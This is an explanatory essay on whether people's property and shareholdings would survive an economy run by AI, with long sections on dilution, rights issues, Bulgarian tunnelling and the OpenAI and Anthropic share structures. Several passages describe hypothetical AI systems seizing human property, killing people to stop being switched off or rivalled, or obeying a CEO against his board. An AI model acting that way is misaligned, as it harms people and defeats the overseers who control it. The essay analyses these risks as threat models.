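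Salib and Goldstein accept that AI property rights would reduce the human share of wealth, but in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* they say faster growth would eventually make up for it. If AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would come out ahead once the economy was more than twice the size it would otherwise have been. That would take about 15 years if rights raised annual growth from 3 to 8 percent. They add that governments could tax and redistribute large fortunes.

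Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author, compares AI systems to taxpayers who support the old. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, he estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly 20 percent of their income to support old people. Few would voluntarily give that much to a retired millionaire in Illinois, but they pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well. AI systems might pay to support humans for the same reason. Patel adds that they might leave if the tax were 99 percent or the law did not let them work.

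If such a tax returned 20 percent of AI owners' gains to people, instead of the 5 percent in the earlier example, the human share of wealth would settle at about 29 percent rather than 9 percent.

American retirees can vote, however, and most taxpayers have old relatives and expect to be old themselves. AI systems might have no such ties to humans, except perhaps the prospect of obsolescence that Assadi describes. They might also have an easier option than exile. A reader's comment under Patel's essay suggests that they would try to change the system by legal means. They could legally cut the 20 percent to 15, and later to 5.

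### Whether the fear of being next prevents gradual loss

Assadi predicts that people will probably avoid total ruin, but not that they will keep everything they own. Assadi told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would be around 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Assadi also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. If humans denied AI systems all rights and ended up fighting them, the settlement might leave people with less than they were due. Assadi even thinks that Jefferson's plan to get most of the Cherokees' land through half-forced sales made economic sense, though not that it was just.

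Small losses are harder to deter because they cause less alarm. Every owner would notice if AI systems took all human property in a week. Cheap share issues and inflation are easier to excuse, and investors already live with these risks and keep investing. American savers lost money to capped interest rates after the Second World War without anything like the Russian collapse.

Suppose people own 9 percent of all wealth and a policy transfers 2 percent of their property to AI owners each year. In the first year, the AI owners would gain from the policy unless the resulting loss of confidence reduced their own wealth by more than about 0.2 percent. If people's property did not grow, they would lose half of it in about 34 years, and no single year's transfer would have to cause a panic.

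AI systems that expected to become obsolete would have some reason to oppose such policies. A retired AI system might own a small stake in a company run by newer ones, and would want strong rules against unfair share issues. Human shareholders would benefit from the same rules. Stable money could also protect both groups if both held bonds. The protection would be much weaker if AI systems kept their wealth in other assets, or moved it before inflation rose, while people were left with deposits and pensions. A rule that applied only to humans would give AI owners even less reason to object.

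Small takings could also spread. Filan imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property, and that once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 such systems acted independently, the chance that at least one would take property would be about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and again suggested that AI systems might police one another. They would have to agree on what counts as theft, which is easier when someone has seized a warehouse than when a board has sold new shares 15 percent too cheaply.

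## The view that human claims would be seized or ignored

Inflation and the sale of new shares below their value take wealth from an owner whose legal title is still respected. Anyone strong enough to ignore the title doesn't need these methods. Some writers therefore expect AI systems far more capable than people to take what they want outright, rather than leave human owners to lose value gradually.

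thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, makes this case in *Dos Capital*, a January 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel that also quotes others who share the view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, complained that people treat human property law like a law of physics. He compared relying on it to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, added that ownership has not held up well under changes of this size in the past. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and the property law of 2025.

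### Why a title might stop counting

These remarks are brief and don't explain why an AI system would want what people own. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the same forum, goes further. Like Kulveit, it argues that property lasts only while someone with enough power backs it. Its example is a chief executive who has made his company's superhuman AI loyal to himself, and whose board votes to dismiss him. The board has the legal right to do so, but the essay calls it doubtful that he would leave, because the AI is loyal to him. An AI system loyal to nobody would have even less reason to obey the board. Patel accepts part of this, writing that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on present laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

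Fear could be a stronger motive for seizure than greed. In the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe, humans and AI systems each have reason to strike first. Filan thinks early AI systems would want to kill people mainly because people might stop them or build rivals with different goals. Slowly eroding people's wealth would do little to remove that threat, because an owner whose shares lose 2 percent of their value a year can still vote them and switch off a data centre.

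People could also seize property. If voters kept control while a few fortunes grew without limit, thezvi would expect them to tax the largest ones heavily or confiscate them. That would hardly hurt someone with a pension and a small index fund, who might even gain. If a small group controlled the AI systems instead, everyone else's property would depend on what that group wanted.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that property could survive, though he sees this as one possibility among many. In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, he notes that AI companies try to train their models to follow a written specification, which includes instructions such as serving users well and obeying national law. If that training still worked on superhuman systems, the new economy would grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value. A chief executive who wanted a personally loyal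 AI would have to publish that aim or hide it from colleagues and the government through months of retraining. Other commenters replied that a whole company might cooperate in such a plan, or that a small committee could push the shareholders aside. Alexander agrees that nobody's property would survive if the training failed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems will do what their makers intend.

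### Abolishing property or excluding people from it

AI systems could discard property altogether, or they could keep it among themselves and leave people out. These outcomes would be equally bad for a human saver, but they require different conditions.

Abolition makes sense for a single system that can do everything itself, an exception Assadi concedes. It makes much less sense for many AI systems that trade with one another, because they would need some way to settle who may use which power station. Without one, they could face a collapse like the one under war communism.

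Excluding humans avoids that problem. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that AI systems might respect one another's property because war would be worse for them, which is often why countries follow international law. People would not be parties to the arrangement, so AI systems could need property rights without needing to respect human ones.

According to thezvi, such exclusion has been common when a group without power held a large part of the wealth. *Dos Capital* gives no examples, but one is Edward I's expulsion of the Jews from England in 1290, when the Crown took their houses and the debts owed to them. Christian landowners kept their estates, and English property law remained in force.

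Assadi's main reason for optimism is that AI owners would fear being next. That fear deters exclusion only if they can imagine the same rule excluding them. They might worry about a rule against owners who do no work, since they could become obsolete, but they would worry less about a rule against humans, because no AI system will ever become human.

### Seizure after a period of gradual loss

Seizure could also follow a long period in which people kept legal ownership of their property. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe both stages in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. In their "dual economy", AI systems control their own income and buy machines, while respecting people's ownership of other machines. The human part of the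 economy grows slowly, and its share shrinks toward zero. Managers under competitive pressure might give AI systems this independence, or the systems might take it by force or operate illegally through human front men.

Their equation for income shows how much depends on continued respect for human title. If AI systems own a fraction ζ of all physical capital *K*, which earns a return *r*, and the tax rate on capital income is τ, people's income from capital is

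(1 − τ)(1 − ζ) *rK*

Suppose people own all capital at first, and later the capital stock is 1,000 times as large but AI systems own 91 percent of it. With no tax and an unchanged return, people's capital income is still 90 times what it was. If AI systems then seize the rest, ζ becomes 1 and this income falls to zero, however large *K* has grown.

Growiec and colleagues think the two economies might come into conflict because they share the planet's limited energy, land and minerals. Sufficiently capable AI could then disregard human property and take all the physical capital. It would set people's incomes, perhaps at zero, and human redistribution policy would no longer matter. They do not estimate how likely this is. Their policy analysis assumes that people avoid a takeover, so the measures they favour, such as giving everyone a stake in capital, would distribute human wealth but not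 protect it from seizure.

This sequence weakens the argument that a smaller human share would be less tempting to take. People might own only 9 percent of all wealth, but if that included the best sites for power plants, AI firms could want those sites badly. The firms could first offer to buy the sites, but seizure becomes more likely if the owners refuse to sell or if taking the land costs less than buying it.

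### What conquerors left to the conquered

*On Owning Galaxies* cites the Aztecs, who had plenty of gold but a weaker army than the Spanish. Assadi replies that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi also describes a Mongol plan to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the Mongols to tax them instead.

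These examples show that overwhelming force does not always lead to total seizure, but the conquered people were useful to their conquerors. Chinese farmers produced something to tax, and a local king could keep order more cheaply than a foreign garrison. Tlaxcala had fought alongside the Spanish. People who lived entirely on dividends would have less to offer an AI government.

#### The Cherokees

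The Cherokee case is more awkward for Assadi, because the Cherokees had done much of what should have made them safe. In Assadi's account, President Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, so that the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokees did so and adopted a government similar to the American one, but white settlers moved onto their land anyway. President Jackson then abandoned Jefferson's policy, and the government sent the Cherokees and other tribes with treaties to what is now Oklahoma.

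The law gave the Cherokee little protection. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia still gave the land away by lottery. Three years later a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that formally sold all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the West. The Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but American soldiers enforced it in 1838, and thousands of people died.

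Assadi argues that the removal was not economically rational. Tribes further west learned that American promises could not be trusted and had more reason to fight, which made later wars more costly. The usual argument about AI risk concerns what a system would do to achieve its goals, so a policy driven by racism and contrary to the country's own interests is weak evidence for it.

But the settlers who received farms benefited from the removal of Native Americans, while soldiers and taxpayers bore much of the later burden. People can profit from pushing through a policy that is foolish for their country. Assadi said the United States should have policed the settlers, as AI systems might police one another. Filan replied that the country would have had difficulty policing Jackson, its president. Assadi blamed a bad political system or voters with bad preferences, and granted that an AI system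 that saw people as Jackson saw Native Americans would be dangerous even with property rights.

The Cherokee case also led Filan to worry that one theft would make others more likely, which Assadi called a chain reaction. Suppose each seizure leads, on average, to *R* further seizures. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *R*) seizures, counting the first. That is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, seizures can continue until there is little left to take. Policing would help by lowering *R*, even if it could not prevent the first seizure.

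In the American case, dispossession spread from one tribe to another but not to the settlers, whose own deeds remained good and who could buy and sell former Cherokee land like any other. This is evidence for exclusion, because it shows that a society can break its promises to one group for decades while its other members go on trusting their own titles.

#### The Tasmanians

Assadi considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational for those who did it. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, though researchers dispute how many. Assadi says that when Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no authority to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered attacks, and the colony eventually moved the surviving Tasmanians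 to a smaller island, where most of them died.

Negotiation was less hopeless than this suggests. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, travelled among the remaining Tasmanians and persuaded most of them to go to Flinders Island, though they had no way to hold the colony to his promises. Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, and many of its members descend from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

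Assadi thinks people's relationship with AI will differ from the Tasmanians' relationship with the settlers, because the gap in capability will start out much smaller and because the Tasmanians and settlers had never shared a system of property. Filan pointed out that the gap between people and AI would presumably become as large eventually. Assadi agreed, but expects people and AI to have shared a property system for a very long time by then.

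The Cherokees had only partly joined the American system. They dealt with the United States through treaties, could not vote in its elections, and under an 1829 Georgia law could not testify in court against a white person. People and AI systems, by contrast, might own shares in the same companies and rely on the same courts. AI owners should then hesitate to seize the human shares, because doing so would mean tampering with a register they also depended on. However, a rule that cancelled only the human entries would be simple to write.

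### How large the gap in power would have to be

AI owners strong enough to seize human property might still prefer to drain it slowly. Suppose they can take a fraction *e* of it each year at no cost, and their own investments grow faster than the human property by *d* a year. Because they forgo that extra growth on whatever they haven't yet taken, the slow method is worth about *e*/(*e* + *d*) of the property's present value. Seizure is the better choice if it costs less than the remaining *d*/(*e* + *d*).

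| Yearly drain | How much faster AI investments grow, per year | Value of draining slowly, as a share of the property | Seizure pays better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 100% | Nothing |
| 2% | 3% | 40% | 60% of the property |
| 2% | 28% | 7% | 93% of the property |

In a fast-growing AI economy, then, slow erosion would be an unattractive way to take a farm or house whose value hardly rises. This would not apply to an index fund that kept pace with AI wealth, since the takers would lose nothing by waiting.

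Seizing property can provoke human resistance, damage the property and alarm other owners. Greater power over people reduces the resistance and probably the damage. It doesn't necessarily reduce the alarm, which depends on the relations among AI systems. A system far stronger than people might leave human property alone for a long time if it had equally strong rivals, while a group only moderately stronger than people might seize it early if every AI owner were sure that the seizures would stop with humans.

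## Whether new shares take value from existing holders

Companies issue shares all the time, often without harming anyone. Existing holders lose if the company sells the new shares to other people for less than they are worth. Such a sale can take an owner's wealth faster than inflation or a cap on interest rates, because it needs only a board meeting.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, of which Elena owns 10. Her stake is worth $100. The company now issues another 100 shares to other people.

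| Price of each new share | Company's value afterwards | Value of each share | Elena's 10 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $2,500 | $12.50 | $125 |
| $10 | $2,000 | $10 | $100 |
| $2 | $1,200 | $6 | $60 |
| Free | $1,000 | $5 | $50 |

Elena's stake falls from 10% to 5% in every row. At $10 she loses nothing, because the company's value doubles as her stake halves. At $15 she gains, because the new shareholders overpay.

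### The size of the transfer

Let the company have *N* old shares, each worth *v*, and sell *M* new ones at price *p*. Afterwards it is worth *Nv* + *Mp*, and each share is worth

(*Nv* + *Mp*) / (*N* + *M*)

Subtracting this from *v* gives the loss on each old share, and multiplying by *N* gives the total transfer from old holders to new ones:

*NM*(*v* − *p*) / (*N* + *M*)

At $2 a share this comes to $400, of which Elena bears $40.

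Existing holders often buy some of the new shares themselves. Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, give a formula for the fraction of their wealth that small holders lose:

*d* × (1 − *k*) × *i* / (1 + *i*)

Here *d* is the discount from the shares' true value, *i* is the number of new shares for each old one, and *k* is the fraction of their proportional allotment that small holders buy. If they buy nothing, *k* is 0, and if they buy enough to keep their percentage, it is 1. For Elena, *d* is 0.8, *i* is 1 and *k* is 0, so she loses 40 percent. If insiders could issue themselves nine free shares for each old one, she would lose 90 percent.

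The law can limit *d* by setting minimum prices and raise *k* through pre-emption rights, which let existing holders buy new shares before anyone else. Some countries also require small holders to approve any issue above a certain size.

The true value of the old shares is hard to determine when the money will pay for something profitable. Suppose the company needs $800 for a plant that will be worth $1,200. It sells 100 shares to its controlling owner at $8 each and ends up worth $2,200, which makes Elena's shares worth $110. But counting the expected profit from the plant, the old shares were worth $14 each before the sale. The company could have raised the $800 by selling about 57 shares at that price, and Elena would have had $140. She has an absolute gain of $10 but a return shortfall of $30. A court that looked only for an absolute loss, as the French judges did in SAICO's case, would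 find nothing wrong.

### How insiders get shares cheaply

A controlling owner can have the board sell them new shares at a low price. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and an owner with 60 of them buys 100 new ones at $2 each. The other holders lose $160 and the owner gains the same amount. The owner's old shares also lose value, but the profit on the new ones more than covers that loss.

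A rights issue looks fairer because the company offers everyone new shares in proportion to what they own. Elena may buy 10 more at $2 each. If she pays the $20, she ends up with 20 shares worth $120 and has lost nothing. If she can't raise the $20 and everyone else buys, she loses close to $40. A low price therefore harms only the holders who don't take part. A controlling owner who knows that small holders are short of cash can choose a large issue, a low price and an early deadline.

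Young companies can reach the same result through a late financing round. A company that is nearly out of money has to accept almost any terms, and the investors offering the money may also sit on its board. At Nine Systems, an American streaming company, a 2002 rescue cut the small shareholders' stake from about 26 percent to 2 percent. Akamai bought the company four years later for about $175 million, so the small shareholders missed almost all of the recovery. A Delaware court found in 2014 that the directors had acted unfairly, but it awarded no damages for the dilution because the old shares had been worth nothing at the time of the rescue. In the formula, *v* was zero, so selling new shares even at a very low price took nothing from the existing holders.

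Companies also pay their staff in shares. If a company gives employees three new shares for every 100 existing ones each year, the other holders' percentage falls by about a quarter in ten years. The employees pay no cash for the shares, but they may accept lower wages in return. The other holders lose nothing if the company saves as much in wages as the shares are worth, but they do lose if directors award themselves more than their work is worth.

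Managers may value the power to issue shares for reasons other than raising money. Ganor (2014) describes new issues as a way for managers to get around shareholders. Because the company's certificate of incorporation caps the number of shares, managers have a reason to keep some authorised shares unissued, even if that means using less efficient forms of pay or finance.

### How pre-emption rights fail

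Delaware law does not give shareholders a pre-emption right by default, and a short deadline can make the right useless to those who have it. Holders who can't afford the new shares can still benefit from the right if they are able to sell it. In Elena's case, the right to pay $2 for a share that will be worth $6 is worth $4. She could sell her ten rights for $40, which would bring her total, including her $60 of shares, back to the original $100.

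Small holders may also refuse to buy new shares because they expect a freezeout, in which the controlling owner forces them to sell, sometimes for far less than their shares are worth. Atanasov and colleagues point out that someone who expects this has little reason to put more money in, even at a large discount.

*Cheap-stock tunneling around preemptive rights* (Fried and Spamann, 2020) shows that pre-emption rights cannot prevent insiders from selling themselves cheap shares when small holders cannot tell whether the price is low. Suppose a controlling owner has 60 shares and outsiders have 40. The owner knows whether each share is worth $5 or $15, but the outsiders think the two are equally likely. The company offers every holder one new share at $10 for each share they own.

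If the shares are worth $15 and the outsiders don't buy, the owner can take all the new shares, and the outsiders lose $100. If the shares are worth $5, the owner stays out. Outsiders who buy their allotment then pay $400 into a company in which the owner still has a large stake, and they lose about $86. Neither always buying nor never buying protects the outsiders, because the new shares may be overpriced or underpriced. If the owner made a binding promise to buy a full allotment, the outsiders could safely do the same.

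The trick wouldn't work at $2, because outsiders would know the shares were cheap in either case. Fried and Spamann therefore find that pre-emption rights stop the most extreme abuses. They note that experienced investors in unlisted companies ask for more protection, such as a cap on new issues or a right to veto them.

According to Fried (2021) in *Rights Offers and Delaware Law*, Delaware judges often regard a rights offer open to all shareholders as equal treatment, so outsiders who did not take part have trouble winning a case. Fried shows that insiders can profit from such offers even when the outsiders are sophisticated and have plenty of money. Rights offers can also shift control of a company. In *Control Expropriation Via Rights Offers*, Ofer argues that courts should treat offers that shift control as takeovers and require boards to get the highest price for control.

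All this depends on how much better insiders understand the company than outsiders do. If that gap widens when AI systems manage companies, as Millidge expects, pre-emption rights will protect human shareholders less than they do now.

### Bulgaria before and after 2002

Bulgaria privatised and listed 1,040 companies in 1998, with few protections for small shareholders. Large investors realised they could buy control cheaply and then "dilute or squeeze out the minority shareholders for next to nothing," as Bernard Black put it in Kellogg Insight's *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes*. Black and his co-authors found usable ownership and delisting records for 822 of the companies. By the end of 2003, 560 of these had increased their number of shares by at least a fifth in one year, left the stock exchange, or both.

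Before the law changed, the typical large issue added 177 new shares for every 100 old ones. Atanasov and colleagues found the prices of only a few of these issues, but those prices clustered at 1 lev, the legal minimum, whatever the shares were trading for.

Shares in Sofarma, one of the most actively traded companies, were priced at around 13 lev in early December 2000. That month the company announced an issue at 1 lev that added 536 new shares for every 100 old ones. If 13 lev was the true value, each share was worth about 2.9 lev afterwards, and a holder who bought none of the new shares lost 78 percent. To avoid a loss, a small holder had to buy the full allotment, which took cash equal to about 41 percent of the value of the existing holding. Small holders as a group bought about two-thirds of their allotment and lost roughly a quarter of their wealth. The actual losses may have been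 larger, because investors who feared dilution would already have pushed the price below the true value.

From 2002 a listed company could issue shares only by giving every shareholder rights that could be traded on the exchange. The new law also made freezeouts fairer by requiring an investor who reached 50, 67 or 90 percent of the shares to offer to buy the rest, at a price that the regulator and most of the small holders approved.

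Atanasov and colleagues compared the size of each large share issue with the fall in the small holders' percentage, for 153 companies. On average, small holders bought none of the new shares before the law and roughly their full proportion afterwards. The researchers also looked at 79 companies that had left the exchange before issuing shares, so the new law did not cover them. Small holders in those companies did no better after 2002 than before, which is good evidence that the law, rather than a general improvement in Bulgarian business, ended the dilution.

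Share prices responded too. The researchers used each company's finances and ownership to estimate how likely its controlling owner was to dilute or delist. In the first quarter of 2002, the ratio of market value to the book value of assets rose by 40 to 80 percent more at high-risk companies than at low-risk ones, depending on how the researchers defined the groups. The new government had also cut the tax on capital gains, but that would have helped both groups. The price evidence is rougher than the evidence on share issues because half the companies traded three times a year or less.

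Reported profits fell at the companies where dilution had been most likely, relative to the others. At a company with dilution risk one standard deviation higher, annual return on assets fell by about 5 percentage points more, when the average return was only 4 percent. Atanasov and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but they think controlling owners had switched from dilution to diverting cash from the business.

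A numerical example in the study shows how a law against dilution and freeze-outs could benefit small holders even if the controlling owner then takes value from them in another way. Before the law, investors think the owner is likely to dilute them and then freeze them out, so by the study's formula they will pay only about 42 percent of what an honestly run company would be worth. After the law prevents both abuses, the owner takes a quarter of the profits instead, and the price rises to 75 percent of that value.

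### Yukos and its subsidiaries

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation in Russia, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that the policy was likely to produce self-dealing on a huge scale in any country that lacked good ways to control it.

Yukos, an oil company run by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, controlled three oil producers that also had outside shareholders. It depressed the value of the outsiders' shares by buying the producers' oil cheaply. In 1999 it proposed that the three companies issue large numbers of new shares to little-known offshore firms. This required three-quarters of the votes, more than Yukos had, so the outside shareholders should have been able to stop it. But shortly before the shareholder meetings, a Russian court barred many of the outsiders from voting, ruling that they had broken competition law by acting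 together, and the proposals passed. At the end of the year Yukos reached a settlement with the best-known outsider, the American investor Kenneth Dart.

Formally, the shareholders had approved the new shares. The outsiders kept their titles but lost their votes when they needed them, so they could not protect the value of their holdings. A voting rule was useful to them only as long as a court would enforce it.

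### How stakes changed at OpenAI

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors' profits were capped. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything left after all investors had reached their caps would go to the nonprofit. The company wanted to issue ordinary shares because investors preferred them, and the Japanese group SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring.

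The restructuring gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the right to appoint the directors.

Without the latest funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent of OpenAI instead of 27 percent. But its smaller stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had agreed to invest.

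It is harder to say whether the Foundation lost value. At the company's valuation of $500 billion, its stake was worth about $130 billion. In exchange, it gave up a claim to everything above the caps. That claim might have been worth nothing if OpenAI did moderately well, or trillions of dollars if AI came to run most of the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz argued at the time that the nonprofit was giving up far more than it received. Whether he was right depends on how likely the extreme outcomes were, which could not be determined from any market price.

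By March 2026 OpenAI had commitments for another $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. The new investors would own about 14 percent. If the company issued no other shares, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 22 percent but be worth about $190 billion. The new investors were buying at a much higher valuation than that of five months earlier, so there is little sign that they got their shares cheaply.

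### What Anthropic sold to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company sold about 956 million new shares and that the whole offering came to a record $81 billion. Anthropic had commitments to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Borrowing had become more expensive, and selling shares let the company raise money without adding to its $6.2 billion of debt.

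At $83 a share and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company had about 18 billion shares, of which roughly 5 percent were new shares sold to the public. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17. If that was their true value, buyers of the new shares gained about $13.5 billion at the expense of earlier holders, or less than 1 percent of what those holders owned. By the second day's close of $88.91, the gain had shrunk to about $5.7 billion. Any transfer went from founders, employees and early investors to the public, the opposite of what happened in Bulgaria.

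Some suppliers also bought shares. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Such deals can make a transfer of value harder to detect, because a supplier could pay full price for its shares and recover some of the money by charging more for equipment. This would have the same effect as a discount on the shares.

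#### Votes without dilution

The public got a fair or even favourable price but almost no voting power. Ordinary investors could buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. Another single share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Neither share has a claim on profits. The October filing includes a warning that public investors' votes will usually make no difference to the election of directors or anything else put to shareholders.

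New shares cannot reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. Someone with 1 percent of the Class A shares has about 0.5 percent of the total vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares and sold the new ones at a fair price, that person would lose half of this voting power but no money.

The founders' control has limits. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company until then, and observes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

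Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against other people's interests and a stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Concentrated votes make it harder for investors who want quicker profits to override that purpose, but they also leave decisions about a powerful technology to a few people.

#### Whether lost votes lead to lost value

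Votes help determine who controls the factors in a claim's value, though they are not one of those factors themselves. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that offer investors some reassurance. Since 1980, American technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that weak voting rights raise returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control. Three years is also short compared with the decades for which a founder may keep that control.

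The less of a company a controller owns, the more that person gains by diverting money from it. A controller with 60 percent of the shares who diverts $100 to a private account loses $60 in share value and gains $40 overall, while one with 2 percent gains $98. Anthropic's co-founders have about 240 million shares each and together own roughly 9 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with a little under 2 percent of the company but still a majority of the votes.

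People who give away most of their fortunes are not the most likely to divert cash from their company, and Delaware's duty of loyalty would apply if they tried. The directors are more likely to reduce shareholders' returns by putting safety ahead of profit, for instance by delaying a product. Shareholders would then earn less, but nobody else would receive the lost profit. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. If so, investors who relied on it may have paid too much for their shares.

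## Whether a diversified investor can keep pace with growth in new firms

A company that sells new shares at a fair price takes nothing from its existing shareholders, though they end up owning a smaller part of it. In much the same way, existing investors own a smaller share of the whole economy when other people start successful companies. To keep up, they could own a little of every company, old and new. Savers can come close to this with companies on the stock exchange, but a lot of growth happens before a company is listed.

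### What an index fund leaves out

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to market value. The best-known list is the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. About $13 trillion tracks it automatically, according to an estimate in *SpaceX is Breaking Capitalism (& Indexing)*.

Such a fund holds no private companies, whose shares don't trade on an exchange. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies held 8 percent of corporate capital in the United States in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. The fund also can't hold companies that don't exist yet. When one of these companies goes public, its founders, employees and early investors keep whatever they have gained up to that point.

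Suppose the companies in an index are worth $1,000 and Omar owns 1 percent of each, worth $10 in total. A new company worth $100 joins the index. To own an equal percentage of every company, Omar sells 91 cents' worth of his old shares and buys 91 cents' worth of the new company. He still has $10, but his share of the market has fallen from 1 percent to 0.91 percent.

Index investors regularly have to buy shares in new companies as these enter the index. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) finds that dividends per share of the S&P 500 have grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than the total dividends that companies pay, and attributes most of the difference to new companies entering the index.

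### The two percent dilution

Bernstein and Arnott (2003) made the gap widely known in *Earnings Growth*, which measured it in two ways. One compared growth in dividends per share with growth in the whole economy for 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. Nine of the countries had suffered heavy destruction in a world war or civil war.

| Yearly average, after inflation | Return on shares | Growth of the economy | Growth of dividends per share | Gap |
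|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.7 points |
| Seven countries with little war damage | 6.4% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.3 points |
| Nine countries with heavy war damage | 4.0% | 2.7% | −1.4% | 4.1 points |
| All sixteen | 5.1% | 2.8% | −0.5% | 3.3 points |

Dividends per share lagged the economy in every country, by 0.2 points a year in Sweden and 7.5 in Japan.

The other method used only American share data from the end of 1925. If the total value of all listed shares rises tenfold while the average price rises fivefold, the number of shares must have doubled. In general, if total value grows by *c* and the price by *r*, the net growth in the number of shares is

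(1 + *c*) / (1 + *r*) − 1

By the end of 2001, total value had grown 5.49 times as much as the price, which means the number of shares had grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year. It rose almost continuously except in the late 1980s, when companies bought back more shares than they issued.

Bernstein and Arnott call this dilution, but it differs from what small shareholders suffered in Bulgaria. When a family firm lists on the exchange, the total value of listed shares rises without anyone losing anything. The 2.3 percent measures how fast other people's claims grew, and only a small part of it may be a transfer from existing holders.

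#### What share buybacks change

A buyback is a share issue in reverse. The company pays cash to the shareholders who sell, and those who remain own a larger fraction of a company with less cash. American companies bought back far more shares after 1982, when a new rule gave them legal protection for doing so. Counting only dividends therefore leaves out much of what shareholders received.

Straehl and Ibbotson (2017), in *The Long-Run Drivers of Stock Returns*, counted both dividends and buybacks, using data from 1871 to 2014. According to a 2017 summary of the same title on the investment site Alpha Architect, payouts per share grew by 1.67 percent a year and output per person by 1.83 percent. From 1901, total payouts grew by 3.27 percent a year and total output by 3.36 percent. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

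On these figures, payouts per share still grew more than one and a half percentage points slower than the whole economy, but population growth accounts for most of the gap. A shareholder who spent every payout roughly kept up with the average American's income, though their share of the economy shrank as the population grew. This is a much milder result than one would expect from the phrase "two percent dilution."

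Payouts per share that only keep up with output per worker may be less comforting in an economy run by AI. AI systems could multiply far faster than people ever have. If most workers were AI systems, the shareholders' part of total output could shrink very quickly.

The gap also varies a good deal by time and place. In 2025 American companies were on course to buy back about $1.2 trillion of their own shares, or 2 to 3 percent of the market's value. Haghani and White (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Stock Buybacks*, say this was far more than companies issued. But L'Her, Masmoudi and Krishnamoorthy (2018), in *Net Buybacks and the Seven Dwarfs*, find that new shares exceeded buybacks in most of the world's markets over two decades, and that net buybacks explain more than 80 percent of the differences in returns.

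### How an owner can fall behind and still do well

American shares returned 6.7 percent a year after inflation during the century in which their dividends grew far more slowly than the economy. Most of that return came from dividends, so the result depended heavily on whether the investor spent or reinvested them. At these rates, an investor who spent every dividend would have 1.8 times the original income after 100 years, while the economy would be 26 times as large. An investor who reinvested them all would have about 650 times the original wealth, if they could have avoided all taxes and fees.

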